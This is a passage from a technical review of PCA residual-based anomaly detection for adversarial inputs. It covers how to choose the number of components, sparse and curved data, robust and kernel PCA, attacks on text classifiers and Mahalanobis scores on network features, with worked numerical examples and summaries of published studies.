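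|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Melamed and colleagues | 86 | 153 | – | – |
| MNIST | Al-Najjar and Megyeri | 53 | 103 | 281 | 458 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Al-Najjar and Megyeri | 16 | 65 | 319 | 619 |
| CIFAR-10 | Melamed and colleagues | 98 | 216 | – | – |

The two counts for MNIST differ at the same percentage, probably because Al-Najjar and Megyeri did not subtract the mean image before computing the components. The mean then counts towards the total, and the first component or so accounts for most of it, so fewer components reach 95%. A percentage is therefore hard to reproduce unless the researchers also give k and describe how they prepared the data.

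On Fashion-MNIST, raising the retained variance from 95% to 99% multiplies k by almost five. At 99.9%, only 165 of the 784 dimensions remain outside P, so Q would receive about 21% of the energy of undirected noise.

### Rules that need only nominal data

A defender who has never seen an attack can still choose k from the nominal data. Statisticians and engineers have proposed many rules for this, most of them for purposes other than detection.

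The **fixed-percentage rule** keeps the fewest components that explain a given share of the variance. This suits compression, where a component's value is the variance it explains. For detection, the squared variances of the discarded components matter more, and the rule ignores how they are distributed.

**Scree plot.** The analyst plots the eigenvalues in descending order and looks for an elbow, where a steep fall gives way to a flat stretch. In the 100-dimensional example, the most obvious elbow on a linear axis comes after the fifth component, where the variance drops from 10 to 1. Stopping there gives an index of 0.17. A logarithmic plot is more useful for choosing the cutoff because it shows that the drop after the twentieth component is larger, a factor of 100 compared with a factor of 10 after the fifth.

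John Horn proposed parallel analysis in 1965 to correct an older rule that keeps every component with above-average variance. The method aims to keep only structure that chance would not produce. The analyst generates uncorrelated random data of the same size, computes its eigenvalues, and keeps each component of the real data whose eigenvalue exceeds the random eigenvalue of the same rank.

In the example, parallel analysis works with 10,000 nominal points but not with 1,000. Suppose the 100 measurements all have the same variance, 0.658. With 10,000 points, the random eigenvalues reach about 0.80 and the fifteen components of variance 1 all measure above 0.9, so the rule keeps all 20 leading components. With 1,000 points, sampling error spreads the eigenvalues out. The twentieth real eigenvalue is typically about 0.79 and the twentieth random one about 0.86, so the rule drops at least one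 component that the detector needs. With 19 components, the index is only 0.57. The older rule would keep all 20, since 0.79 is above the average.

*The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)* (Gavish and Donoho, 2013) models the data matrix as a low-rank signal plus white noise (independent noise with the same standard deviation σ in every entry) and derives the singular-value cutoff that minimises the mean squared error of the recovered signal when the matrix is large. For an n-by-n matrix, the analyst discards singular values below (4/√3)√n σ, or about 2.309√n σ. If σ is unknown, the cutoff is 2.858 times the median singular value. Other matrix shapes have other constants. Dividing the squared singular values of the centred data matrix by n − 1, where n is the number of samples, gives the PCA eigenvalues.

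The cutoff lies above the largest singular value that noise alone would produce, which is about 2√n σ for a square matrix, because the direction of a component just above the noise is estimated so badly that including it would increase the error. For 1,000 points in the 100-dimensional example, the cutoff corresponds to a variance of 0.025. The tail components have measured variances of at most about 0.017 and the leading ones have far more, so the rule keeps only the 20 leading components.

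The rule suits this example because the tail variances are all equal, as they are for white noise. In photographs the tail variances keep falling, so the median singular value does not measure a noise level and the proof that the rule is optimal does not apply. The rule also minimises denoising error, and it gives the best choice for detection here only because the gap is so wide.

**Cross-validation** fits the model to part of the data and adds components as long as they improve its predictions for the rest. To test those predictions, the analyst hides some of the numbers in each held-out point and predicts them from the others. Measuring Q on complete held-out points doesn't work, because adding components never lengthens a residual and the error would keep falling until k = d. Cross-validation optimises the prediction of missing values in clean data, which is not the same as detecting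 adversarial noise.

**Variance of reconstruction error.** This rule comes from process monitoring. If one sensor fails, an engineer can estimate its true reading by sliding the data point along that sensor's axis until Q is as small as possible. Qin and Dunia (2000), in *Determining the number of principal components for best reconstruction*, choose the k that minimises the variance of the error in such estimates. For a fault along a direction ξ of length 1, with coordinates ξi along the components, this variance is

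Σλiξi² / (Σξi²)²

with both sums running over the tail. If k is too small, large variances remain in the top sum. If k is too large, little of ξ remains in the tail and the bottom approaches zero. The criterion therefore has a minimum, which Qin and Dunia regard as its main advantage. Valle, Li and Qin (1999), in *Selection of the number of principal components*, complain that most other criteria only rise or only fall as k grows, which leaves the stopping point to the analyst's judgement.

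For a direction spread evenly over all the components in the example, the variance is 0.042 at k = 18, 0.0125 at k = 20 and 0.025 at k = 60, so this rule also picks 20. This rule is more closely related to detection than the others, because the reciprocal of the variance is the squared signal-to-noise ratio for detecting a shift of length 1 along ξ when the defender knows ξ and measures only the residual's component along ξ⊥. Q uses the whole residual because the defender doesn't know the direction, so the best k for Q can be different.

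### Tuning on known faults or attacks

If examples of the anomaly are available, the defender can choose the k that detects them best. Tamura and Tsujita (2004), in *A Study on the Selection of Model Dimensions and Sensitivity*, do this for faults in a simulated chemical plant with 16 sensors. Their criterion is the Q of a faulty point divided by the control limit. It resembles the detectability index, but the top includes the clean residual and the bottom is the limit instead of the standard deviation. The rules disagreed widely about how many components to keep:

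| Rule | Flow sensor with a constant offset | Pressure sensor that drifts | Pressure sensor with random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Scree plot | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Eigenvalue limit | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 80% of variance | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Variance of reconstruction error | 2 | 11 | 12 |
| Tamura and Tsujita's criterion | 4 | 12 | 13 |

In new simulation runs, the k from Tamura and Tsujita's criterion gave the highest sensitivity for all three sensor faults. The rules in the first four rows give the same k for every fault, which was well below the best k for the two pressure sensors.

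The best k also differs greatly between faults, so tuning on just one is risky. When Tamura and Tsujita sought a single k for all the faults they studied, weighted equally, their criterion gave k = 11. At k = 11, Q was poor at detecting the flow sensor's offset, because most of the offset lay inside P. They suggest detecting it with a second statistic that measures distance within P. Minimising the variance of reconstruction error over the same faults gave k = 2, because the offset is very hard to reconstruct with a larger model, but Q was then insensitive to the other faults.

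Wang and Yu (2004), in *基于故障诊断性能优化的主元个数选取方法* (roughly, "choosing the number of principal components by optimising fault diagnosis"), also base the choice of k on detection. They use the smallest fault the detector can catch, considering both the residual and the distance within P.

Tuning k is riskier against an attacker than against a broken sensor, because attackers can change their methods. In the 100-dimensional example, suppose the defender tunes on attacks of norm 1 whose energy is spread evenly across the last 40 components. The index is 7.9 at k = 20 and 11.2 at k = 60, so the defender would choose 60. A later attack of the same size in components 21 to 60 would also have an index of 7.9 at k = 20, but it would have no effect on Q at k = 60.

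Tuning k can also make published results look better than they are. If researchers try many values of k on the test attacks and report the best AUROC, they have used knowledge of those attacks that no defender would have in practice. They can avoid this by choosing k on one kind of attack and testing on others, or by reporting results for every k.

Another way to avoid depending on one choice is to monitor models of every size at once, which Tamura and Tsujita suggest if there is enough computing power. However, false alarms accumulate. With 16 models and a 1% false-alarm rate for each, up to 16% of clean points could set off at least one alarm, so each model's alarm threshold would have to be higher.

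The limits can also be too low at high k. Tamura and Tsujita set their limits for a 5% false alarm rate, but on 10,000 new normal measurements the rate reached about 40% for several of the largest models. Raising the limit two- to threefold brought it back below 5%. They report that their chosen k still had an advantage, because sensitivity varied much more between models than the size of the false alarms did. A defender who compares values of k should still set each limit on held-out data, or a model may seem sensitive only because its limit is too low.

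### How much the choice matters in practice

The strongest evidence that small changes in k can matter comes from internet traffic. In *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, Ringberg, Soule and colleagues (2007) analysed a week of data from each of two research networks, Abilene in the United States and Geant in Europe, and inspected the alarms by hand to count the false ones. With Geant's traffic grouped by the router where it entered the network, between 3.1% and 15.8% of alarms were false as k varied from 2 to 6. With the same traffic grouped by incoming link, the share rose from 9.2% at k = 6 to 31.6% at k = 8.

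Ringberg and colleagues also found that a fixed percentage of variance would have been a poor guide. For Abilene's incoming links, the elbow in the scree plot fell between 2 and 6 components, which captured less than half of the variance, while reaching 90% would have taken at least 95 components. They argue that P should capture the regular daily and weekly patterns in traffic, whatever share of the variance those patterns hold.

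None of the automatic rules they tried was reliable:

- The scree plot usually came within one or two components of the best k, but even an error that small could greatly increase the share of false alarms.
- Parallel analysis kept more than 10 components on an Abilene dataset where 5 worked best.
- An earlier rule stops before the first component along which the data ever stray more than three standard deviations from their mean. On Geant it kept 2 components instead of 3, which tripled the share of false alarms. On one Abilene dataset it kept none at all.

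However, Ringberg and colleagues inspected only what PCA had flagged, so they could not count the anomalies it missed. Their "best" k is a judgement about the balance between the number of alarms and the share that were false.

Lendering and colleagues found much less sensitivity when they looked for defects in industrial products. Their detector, SubspaceAD, applies PCA to a vision network's description of small patches of each photograph and keeps 99% of the variance. They compared levels from 95% to 100% on two collections of photographs, MVTec-AD and VisA. These are the AUROCs for deciding whether a photograph contains a defect:

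| Retained variance | MVTec-AD, one normal photograph | MVTec-AD, four | VisA, one normal photograph | VisA, four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 98.0% | 98.4% | 92.2% | 93.7% |
| 97% | 98.1% | 98.5% | 92.4% | 93.9% |
| 99% | 98.1% | 98.4% | 92.5% | 94.1% |
| 100% | 45.6% | 40.5% | 35.3% | 38.3% |

Varying the retained variance between 95% and 99% made almost no difference. If the defender keeps every component, the residual is zero apart from rounding errors, so Q would fail wherever the anomalies lay. The collapse at 100% therefore doesn't confirm that anomalies lie mainly in the residual subspace, although Lendering and colleagues say it does. The stable results up to 99% are better evidence, since they show that the defects remained detectable in the last 1% of the variance. That stability may not carry over to adversarial noise. A scratch or a missing part can change a patch's description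 far more than the clean variation does, and a signal that large can be detected even with a poor choice of k.

*GradPCA* (2025) reports similar stability when PCA is applied to a network's gradients to detect inputs unlike the training data. Changing the retained variance level within reasonable limits usually changed detection accuracy by only 1 to 2%. The best level depended on the dataset and the network, with no clear way to choose it in advance, so *GradPCA* recommends the highest level that is computationally practical. This suits its setting because the number of components is at most one less than the number of classes (nine for CIFAR-10). The same advice would be bad for Q on images because the highest level leaves no residual.

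With very little nominal data, the percentage of variance retained becomes misleading. *AEGIS* (Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2026) uses PCA to detect pipetting errors by a laboratory robot from short sequences of camera images. The study had only 26 normal sequences. A model fitted to all 26 would retain 100% of their variance with at most 25 components, even though new normal sequences also vary in other directions.

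*A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for detecting abnormal screens in Atari games, including screens with adversarial noise. The method takes 512 numbers from inside the agent's network for each screen and usually reduces them to 50 principal components. In tests on three games, detection accuracy tended to rise with the number of components kept, which seems to favour keeping as many as possible. However, accuracy declined slightly for random and adversarial noise on Breakout.

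However, their score is the Mahalanobis distance inside P, which squares each kept coordinate and divides it by that component's variance. Keeping more components adds low-variance directions to this score and removes them from Q. Zhang and colleagues conclude that low-variance components contain useful information about anomalies, which is a reason to leave those components in the tail when using Q.

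## Sparse, discrete and structured data

Choosing the number of components k carefully only helps if some small k fits the data. Word counts, categorical fields and strongly curved data may have no such k. Even when the PCA subspace fits well, the residual norm can miss an attack that changes only a few coordinates.

### Rare words and categorical fields

Suppose an attacker changes a single feature j by an amount a. A feature's loading on a component is its entry in that component. Let hj be the sum of feature j's squared loadings on the kept components, and let rj be the clean residual at that feature. The off-subspace energy is a²(1 − hj) and the cross term is 2a rj, so

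change in Q = a²(1 − hj) + 2a rj

Each hj lies between 0 and 1, and they sum to k. If hj is close to 1, the feature practically has a kept component to itself, and changing the feature's value barely affects Q.

A defender might record which of 5,020 words occur in each document, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. Suppose 20 common words each occur in half the documents and 5,000 rare words each occur in 1% of them. If all the words occur independently, the covariance matrix is diagonal, with a variance of 0.25 for each common word and 0.0099 for each rare word. The rare words together still account for 91% of the total variance, so retaining 95% of it takes 4,745 components.

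If the defender keeps only the 20 common words, hj is 0 for every rare word. An innocent document contains 50 rare words on average, and each of them is ten standard deviations above its own mean. For a document with N rare words,

Q = 0.98N + 0.5

Q is therefore just a count of rare words. Its standard deviation is 6.9, because N varies by about 7 between documents. An attacker who replaces a common word with a rare synonym raises Q by 0.98, or 0.14 standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of 54%. Ten such replacements raise Q by 1.4 standard deviations, and a limit that flags about 1% of unaltered documents would catch only 14% of these attacks. Replacing one rare word with another doesn't change Q at all, because the cross term cancels the added energy.

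The Gaussian formula √(2Σλi²) gives Q a standard deviation of 0.99, one-seventh of the true value. A threshold set under the Gaussian assumption to flag 1% of clean documents would flag about 35% of them.

Keeping more components doesn't help. The rare words all have the same variance, so PCA keeps arbitrary mixtures of them. With 4,745 components, hj averages 0.945 across the rare words, so an extra rare word adds only about 0.055 to Q. The ordinary variation in Q shrinks no faster than this contribution.

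Categorical data have a similar problem under one-hot encoding, which gives each possible value its own column and puts a 1 in the column that applies. If a field has m equally likely values, m − 1 components have variance 1/m and one has variance zero. The zero-variance component detects only invalid entries, such as two values at once, and does not change when an attacker swaps one valid value for another.

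Buntine and Jakulin argue in *Discrete Component Analysis* that PCA is poorly suited to large sparse tables of counts. A short Dr. Seuss passage they cite uses 19 different words, so with a vocabulary of 1.5 million words, the other 1,499,981 entries are zero. PCA measures error by squared distance, which puts rare events far from everything else, and the Gaussian distribution underestimates how often they happen. For instance, a word with a 1% chance of appearing at each position occurs five or more times in about 0.34% of 100-word texts, but a Gaussian approximation gives 0.02%.

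Buntine and Jakulin prefer models that treat counts as Poisson or multinomial and build their averages from non-negative components. A document with a low likelihood under such a model is unusual. A better distribution would correct the false-alarm rate, but it would not necessarily detect more attacks. In the example above, each extra rare word multiplies the likelihood by the same factor, so the likelihood ranks documents in the same order as Q. A model can detect a substituted word only if it has learned which words normally occur together.

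### Changes to a few coordinates

Q also works poorly for local changes, even when the data fit a small subspace. Suppose five sensors normally agree, so that P is the line through (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), and all of them read 2. An attacker raises the last reading to 7. The projection becomes (3, 3, 3, 3, 3) and the residual (−1, −1, −1, −1, 4), which gives Q = 20. This matches a²(1 − hj), with hj = 0.2 and a = 5. Of this energy, 16 falls on the altered sensor and 4 on the others. In general, a share 1 − hj stays on the altered feature.

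Adding up all the squared residuals discards this information about location. In the 100-dimensional example with 80 tail components of variance 0.01, suppose every hj is 0.2 and an attacker adds 0.2 units of off-subspace energy. The defender could use Q or instead look at the largest single entry of the residual. With both limits set for 1% false alarms, the detection rates are:

| Where the off-subspace energy falls | Q | Largest single entry |
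|---|---|---|
| From a change to one coordinate | 21% | 72% |
| Spread evenly over the residual | 21% | 3.5% |

The better score depends on the attack. A defender who uses both has to raise both limits to keep the false-alarm rate the same.

Bunzel and Siwakoti (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, measure where the residual concentrates. They study attackers who alter the timing of malicious network traffic so that an intrusion detector takes it for normal. The system turns 235 packets into a 235-by-235 image with one row per packet, and the first 32 columns encode the time since the previous packet. An autoencoder, rather than PCA, reconstructs the image. The score is

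S = (absolute residual in the timing columns) / (absolute residual in all columns)

and the detector raises an alarm when S is at least 0.160. If the residual were spread evenly over the columns, S would be 32/235, or 0.136.

The detector caught 38,947 of 39,058 altered images, or 99.7%, with 2 false alarms on an equal number of clean ones. For internet-connected cameras, the average score rose from about 0.037 on clean traffic to 0.32 under attack. For ARP spoofing, in which one device impersonates another on a local network, it rose only from 0.12 to 0.19. On one smart light bulb, the detector caught just 28% of altered port scans and 24% of altered service-detection traffic.

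Bunzel and Siwakoti chose the timing columns because they knew this attack changes only those columns, and they assumed the attacker was unaware of the detector. They acknowledge that an attacker could evade the detector by changing other fields. They also tested the detector on images held in memory. Saving the altered traffic as packets requires rounding the times to whole microseconds, which largely undid the attack's effect on the intrusion detector. The 99.7% therefore applies to images, and working attacks on a real network might look different.

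Bin and colleagues want to identify the features responsible for a high Q. They consider it meaningless to interpret a PCA residual directly because each tail component mixes all the features. That seems too strong when hj is small, since most of the added energy then stays on the altered feature, but their solution is still useful when hj is large. They replace the tail components with another set of perpendicular directions that span the same space, which leaves Q unchanged, and look for directions that each involve only a few features. In one artificial dataset, normal records satisfy relations such as A ≈ B, so a tail component that contains only A and B shows directly when an anomaly breaks that relation.

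### Separating a sparse change from the subspace

In the five-sensor example, PCA spreads part of the change over the unaltered sensors because it minimises squared error. Minimising the sum of absolute residuals instead would give the median reading, 2, and a residual of (0, 0, 0, 0, 5), which correctly attributes the whole change to the last sensor.

Candès, Li and colleagues (2009), in *Robust Principal Component Analysis?*, apply a similar idea to a whole data matrix M. They model it as L + S, where L has low rank, so that its columns lie in a small subspace, and S is sparse, with few nonzero entries. Their method, Principal Component Pursuit, solves

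minimise ‖L‖* + λ‖S‖₁ subject to L + S = M

The nuclear norm ‖L‖* is the sum of L's singular values, and penalising it favours low rank. ‖S‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of S's entries, and penalising it favours sparsity. λ is set to 1/√n, where n is the larger dimension of the matrix.

They prove that for an n-by-n matrix this recovers L and S exactly, with high probability, if

- the nonzero entries of S are in random positions and make up no more than some fixed fraction of the matrix
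- the rank of L is at most a constant times n/(μ(log n)²)

The entries of S can be arbitrarily large. The number μ measures how strongly L's singular vectors concentrate on a few coordinates. If data points are the columns of M, one of the conditions that define μ is

hj ≤ μk/d for every feature j

where k is the rank of L. Since the average hj is k/d, μ must be at least the largest hj divided by the average. In the word example, each common word has hj = 1, so μ is at least 5,020/20, or 251, and the theorem's limit on the rank becomes very strict. The underlying problem is that a pattern involving a single word is both low-rank and sparse, so the method has no clear basis for assigning it to L or S.

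Candès and colleagues suggest text as an application, with L capturing the words that documents share and S the few key words that distinguish each one. Unaltered documents therefore also have nonzero entries in S, so a defender would still have to decide which sparse changes are suspicious.

The low-rank plus sparse model suits attacks on a few pixels or sensors better than the usual L∞ attack on images, which changes almost every pixel slightly. *Stable Principal Component Pursuit* (2010) adds a term for small dense noise, but that term would absorb a typical L∞ perturbation along with ordinary noise. *Robust PCA via Outlier Pursuit* (2010) handles corruption of whole data points instead of scattered entries, so it is more relevant when the fitting data contain attacked examples.

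### Clusters and curved data

When clean points form a circle, PCA keeps the whole plane, so even the empty centre has Q = 0. Keeping only one component doesn't help, because points spread evenly around a circle of radius R then have an average Q of R²/2, while the centre still has Q = 0.

PCA also cannot represent the gaps between clusters, so its residual can miss anomalies there. If clean data form two tight groups at (3, 0) and (−3, 0), PCA keeps the line through them, and a point at the empty midpoint has zero residual. Ruff and colleagues treat data near a finite number of prototypes separately from data near a surface.

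Curved data can also have a flat spectrum. A picture of one bright dot that can appear anywhere along a row of m pixels has one degree of freedom, the dot's position. But its pixel values are identical to the one-hot encoding of a field with m values, so PCA finds m − 1 components of equal variance.

Per-class PCA fits a separate subspace to each class. Suppose ten classes in 200 dimensions each vary along ten directions of their own. Ignoring differences between the class means, one PCA for all the data needs 100 components and leaves 50% of the energy of undirected noise in the tail, while a PCA for each class needs only 10 and leaves 95%. Per-class PCA also detects changes that move a point along another class's directions.

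The defender can fit a separate PCA subspace to each class and score a point by its residual from the subspace of the class that the model predicts. A successful attack changes the predicted class, so the residual is measured from the wrong subspace and will probably be larger. But clean points that the model misclassifies also tend to cause false alarms. Each subspace is also fitted to fewer points, and a rare class may have too few.

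Mixtures of subspaces don't need class labels. The algorithm groups the data and fits a subspace to each group, usually by alternating between the two steps. If it divides the circle into twelve equal arcs and fits a line to each, Q is at most 0.0005R² for clean points and about 0.98R² for the centre. But each line extends forever, so a point far outside the circle can still have Q = 0. The defender has to choose the number of groups as well as k, and the algorithm may settle on a poor grouping.

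Kernel PCA computes nonlinear features of each point and applies PCA to those. For points (x1, x2) on the circle, one suitable set of features is

φ(x) = (x1², x2², √2 x1x2)

On the circle, x1² + x2² always equals R², so the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 has no variance. If the defender keeps the other two directions, a point at distance ρ from the centre has

Q = (ρ² − R²)²/2

This is zero for clean points and R⁴/2 at the centre, as one would want.

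The kernel k(x, y) = (xᵀy)² gives the inner product of the feature vectors φ(x) and φ(y) without computing either. This matters for the Gaussian kernel, exp(−γ‖x − y‖²), because it corresponds to infinitely many features. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that exact kernel PCA on N training points needs an N-by-N matrix, with memory proportional to N² and computing time to N³. For ImageNet's 1,281,167 training images, that matrix would take about 13 terabytes at eight bytes per entry.

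Fang and colleagues try two cheaper approximations when using kernel PCA to detect inputs unlike the training data:

- Random Fourier features replace the infinite list with a manageable number of cosines of random combinations of the inputs.
- The Nyström method describes each point by its similarity to a limited set of training points, called landmarks.

Fang and colleagues use the training points about which the classifier is least confident as landmarks. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) uses 2,000 to 5,000 landmarks and tunes the retained variance level between 85% and 99%. It notes that Fang and colleagues' method improved on linear PCA and needed much less computation than nearest-neighbour search. That result concerns unfamiliar data and may not carry over to adversarial perturbations of familiar data.

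The kernel also has to suit the data. If a Gaussian kernel is too narrow, every point is similar only to itself, so the kernel matrix is close to the identity and its spectrum is flat again. Changing the kernel changes how the score responds to noise, so the formula for what a perturbation adds to Q no longer applies in the original input space.

### Attacks on text

An attacker can shift a pixel by a tiny amount but can only replace, insert or delete words. Most text classifiers turn each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Even a synonym can have a quite different embedding, so a change that seems small to a reader can greatly change the network's input.

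Raina and Gales (2022), in *Residue-Based Natural Language Adversarial Attack Detection*, predicted that attacks on text would leave traces along the central PCA components of a network's sentence embeddings. They reasoned that a successful attack must change the leading components, because the classifier relies on them. The encoder suppresses almost everything along the last components, so side effects are most likely to appear along the central ones. They call these side effects residue, which is different from the PCA residual.

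In a test of the prediction, a detector was trained on only five consecutive components of the embeddings of a Twitter emotion dataset. The leading components mattered most for classification, but the detector did best with components 5 to 10. PCA that retains 95% of the variance could easily keep those components, and Q would then exclude them.

Their full detector is a linear classifier trained on the whole embeddings of clean and attacked texts. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. When half the texts are attacked, flagging every text gives an F1 of 0.67.

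| Dataset | Words replaced | Residue detector | Rare-word detector | Attack success, unaware attacker | Attack success, aware attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 25 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 70% | 19% |
| Twitter | 6 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 77% | 23% |
| AG News | 40 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 65% | 16% |
| DBpedia | 25 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 52% | 14% |

The rare-word detector replaces unusual words with common ones and checks whether the prediction changes. On DBpedia, a detector that measures the classifier's uncertainty scored 0.90, better than either of the other two.

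Some of these attacks were not subtle. *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Yoo, Jang and colleagues, 2022) reports a median length of 44 words for AG News texts, so replacing 40 words would rewrite almost all of a typical text. The aware attacker in the last column simply rejected any replacement word that set off the detector, and a more thorough search might have succeeded more often.

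Raina and Gales attribute the residue to the discreteness of text. To test this, they also attacked the Twitter classifier by changing its word embeddings continuously, which a real attacker could not do. The average shift along the components fell from 1.20 clean standard deviations with word replacement to 0.68, and the detector's F1 was 0.67, no better than flagging everything. However, the word replacements changed the input embeddings by an average L2 norm of 50.2, compared with 5.35 for the continuous attack. Size alone might explain the difference, since the word replacements had about 88 times the energy.

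Yoo and colleagues fit their detector without attacked examples. They use kernel PCA to reduce the classifier's features to 100 dimensions, then fit a Gaussian to each class with a method that limits the influence of outliers. They flag texts that have low density under this model. Unlike Q, this score measures position within the kept subspace, not the residual.

Yoo and colleagues' detector had an AUROC of 97.7% for a BERT classifier of IMDB reviews under the word-replacement attack TextFooler. A plain Gaussian fit had 94.5%, and the rare-word detector had 87.1%. On SST-2, a set of much shorter film reviews, Yoo and colleagues' detector had 87.7%. Attackers who knew of the method and pushed texts further into the wrong class reduced its IMDB figure to 94.7%. Yoo and colleagues say that an attacker with full access to the model could easily evade the detector, although the resulting texts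 had more grammatical errors and strayed further from the original meaning.

These two studies suggest that attacks on text can leave strong signals in components that Q would discard. They don't test how well the residual itself would detect those attacks.

Melamed and Caruana (2023, *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers*) look for directions outside the data without relying on a fitted subspace. Their IMDB classifier represents each review as 500 words with 64 numbers each, or 32,000 numbers in all. About 4,000 principal components hold 95% of the variance, and some of the unused dimensions come from padding in short reviews. They build on an earlier result that a network's gradient outside the data subspace depends mainly on its random starting weights, so two networks trained on the same data from different starting weights should have nearly unrelated gradients there.

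One method is to train several networks and compare their gradients for each word. A large gradient that differs between networks probably points away from the data, while a smaller one on which the networks agree probably reflects a real pattern. In a negative film review, the words with the largest gradients were mostly neutral, but this method picked out phrases such as "poor story" and "impossible plot".

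Melamed and Caruana use this method to explain predictions, which they consider easier than detecting attacks because nobody is trying to defeat the explanation. The method would also be a noisy test for single words. Two unrelated directions in 64 dimensions have an average absolute cosine similarity of about 0.1, so some words will seem aligned by chance.

### Checks on nominal data

A defender can find many of these problems before collecting any attacks, starting with the spectrum. If no small k leaves a low-variance tail, Q is unlikely to work. The values of hj then show which features an attacker could change without much effect on Q. Features that never vary, such as the always-zero border pixels on MNIST, deserve a separate check because any change to them is suspicious.

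Dividing the standard deviation of Q on held-out data by the typical rise from a single edit gives a rough idea of how large an attack must be to be noticeable in Q. In the word example, 6.9/0.98 is about 7, so an attacker can add about seven rare words before Q rises by one standard deviation.

For sparse data, the defender should also plot Q against the number of nonzero entries. Suppose half the documents in the example are short, with 25 rare words on average, and half are long, with 75. A single limit at 1% false alarms allows about 93 rare words, so adding ten to a short document almost never sets off an alarm. Keeping an extra component that tracks length hardly helps, since it lowers Q by only about 0.125 for a typical long document. Separate limits for short and long documents work better. Set at 1% false alarms in each group, they would catch about 30% of attacks that add ten rare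 words to a short document.

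## Residual scores on a network's internal features

A defender can apply PCA to a network's internal features instead of its inputs. For each input x, a chosen layer produces D numbers, the features h(x). The defender fits PCA to the features of nominal inputs and scores a new input by the squared length of its feature residual.

Computing the residual on a network's internal features can help when PCA fits the raw inputs poorly. A network can turn curved or scattered data into features that vary mainly along a few directions, so a small k may be enough. SubspaceAD, the detector of product defects, already works on features of this kind. Features may also make an attack easier to detect. To fool a classifier, an attack has to move the final features far enough to change the prediction, even if it barely changes the pixels, so the network usually amplifies the perturbation relative to ordinary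 variation.

### How the network reshapes a perturbation

A perturbation δ of the input changes the features by

Δ = h(x + δ) − h(x) ≈ Jδ

where the Jacobian J is a D-by-d table of the rates at which each feature changes with each input number. The approximation holds for small δ. The earlier formula for Q still applies, with Δ in place of δ, so only the part of Δ outside the feature subspace can change the score.

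Counting dimensions no longer predicts how large that part is, even for undirected pixel noise, because J stretches some directions and shrinks others. Suppose a layer has 100 inputs and 100 features. It multiplies five input directions by 10 and the other 95 by 0.5, and their outputs stay at right angles. Noise with energy 1, spread evenly over the inputs, gives the features an energy of 5 along the amplified directions and 0.24 along the rest. With k = 5, counting dimensions would put 95% of the noise in the residual. The true share depends on which directions PCA keeps:

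- If clean inputs vary equally in every direction, the amplified directions have the largest feature variance. PCA keeps them, and only 4.5% of the noise energy enters the residual.
- If clean inputs hardly vary along the amplified directions, PCA keeps five others, and 99.8% of the noise energy enters the residual.

Researchers have used feature scores to look for three different targets:

- small adversarial perturbations
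- out-of-distribution inputs, which come from a different source than the training data, such as photographs of house numbers given to a classifier of animals and vehicles
- harmful prompts, which ask a language model for dangerous help in ordinary, fluent language

A score that detects adversarial inputs, out-of-distribution inputs or harmful prompts can easily miss the other two kinds. Of the three, only an adversarial input is a slightly altered copy of a clean one. An out-of-distribution input may differ from the training data in every respect, and a language model may interpret a harmful prompt correctly.

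### Li and Li's hidden-layer PCA

Li and Li (2016), in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, applied PCA to the first fully connected layer of VGG, an ImageNet classifier. They compared 50,000 clean images with 4,000 attacked ones. The groups overlapped along the two leading components. Attacked images varied less than clean ones along the first 500 to 700 components and more along the last 1,000 to 1,500. Some attacked images lay 5 or 10 standard deviations from the mean along a tail component, with the standard deviation computed from clean images.

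The reduced variation along the leading components seems to reflect a weaker response from the network. Clean images had, on average, about one class with a raw output above 20, while only about one attacked image in 100 had any. The network was still over 90% confident in its wrong answers, because softmax, which converts raw outputs into probabilities, depends on the differences between the raw outputs. With 1,000 classes, a top output of 20 gives 95.7% confidence if all the others are 10, while a top output of only 12 gives 99.4% if all the others are 0.

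Li and Li used the tail coordinates to build a classifier that separated attacked from clean images with more than 99% accuracy. They abandoned it because the tail contributes almost nothing to the network's prediction, so an attacker who knew about the detector could remove the traces there without spoiling the attack.

Their replacement uses the outputs of the convolutional layers, which are lists of numbers, one list for each position in the image. It projects these lists onto principal components, divides each coordinate by its standard deviation on clean images, and averages the absolute values over all positions. A series of classifiers trained on clean and attacked images then uses these averages, along with extreme values and percentiles, to decide whether an image has been attacked. The detector was 90.7% accurate on VGG and 83.4% on AlexNet, an older network. In early tests on VGG,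 the first layer alone was enough to identify more than 80% of clean images without mistaking any attacked image for a clean one.

Carlini and Wagner tested the method on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with their own stronger attack, which they also used to train the detector. On MNIST, the first stage caught 62% of attacks with 37% false positives. On CIFAR-10, it caught 56% with 40% false positives. They did not design the attack to evade the detector. Some of the drop from Li and Li's results could come from the change of dataset, since Li and Li had used ImageNet.

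Carlini and Wagner also report false-positive rates of 92% and 98% for the whole series, but they describe a series that rejects an image if any stage does. In Li and Li's design, any stage can clear an image, and only images that every stage flags count as attacks. That rule reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. If two independent stages performed like the first one on MNIST, together they would catch 38% of attacks with 14% false positives.

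### The Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point lies from the mean relative to the spread of the data in each direction. Its square is

M² = (h − μ)ᵀC⁻¹(h − μ) = c1²/λ1 + … + cD²/λD

where C is now the covariance matrix of the clean features and ci is the centred point's coordinate along component i. Q weights all the tail coordinates equally and ignores the kept ones. M² includes every component and weights it by 1/λi, so the last ones count most.

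Suppose a layer has 512 features. Nine principal components have variance 1, the next 90 have 0.01 and the last 413 have 0.0001. The defender keeps the first nine components. The table shows how many clean standard deviations different changes add to each score under the Gaussian model, ignoring the cross terms.

| Change to the features | Rise in Q | Rise in M² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 along a component with variance 1 | 0 | 0.03 |
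| 1 along a component with variance 0.01 | 7.5 | 3.1 |
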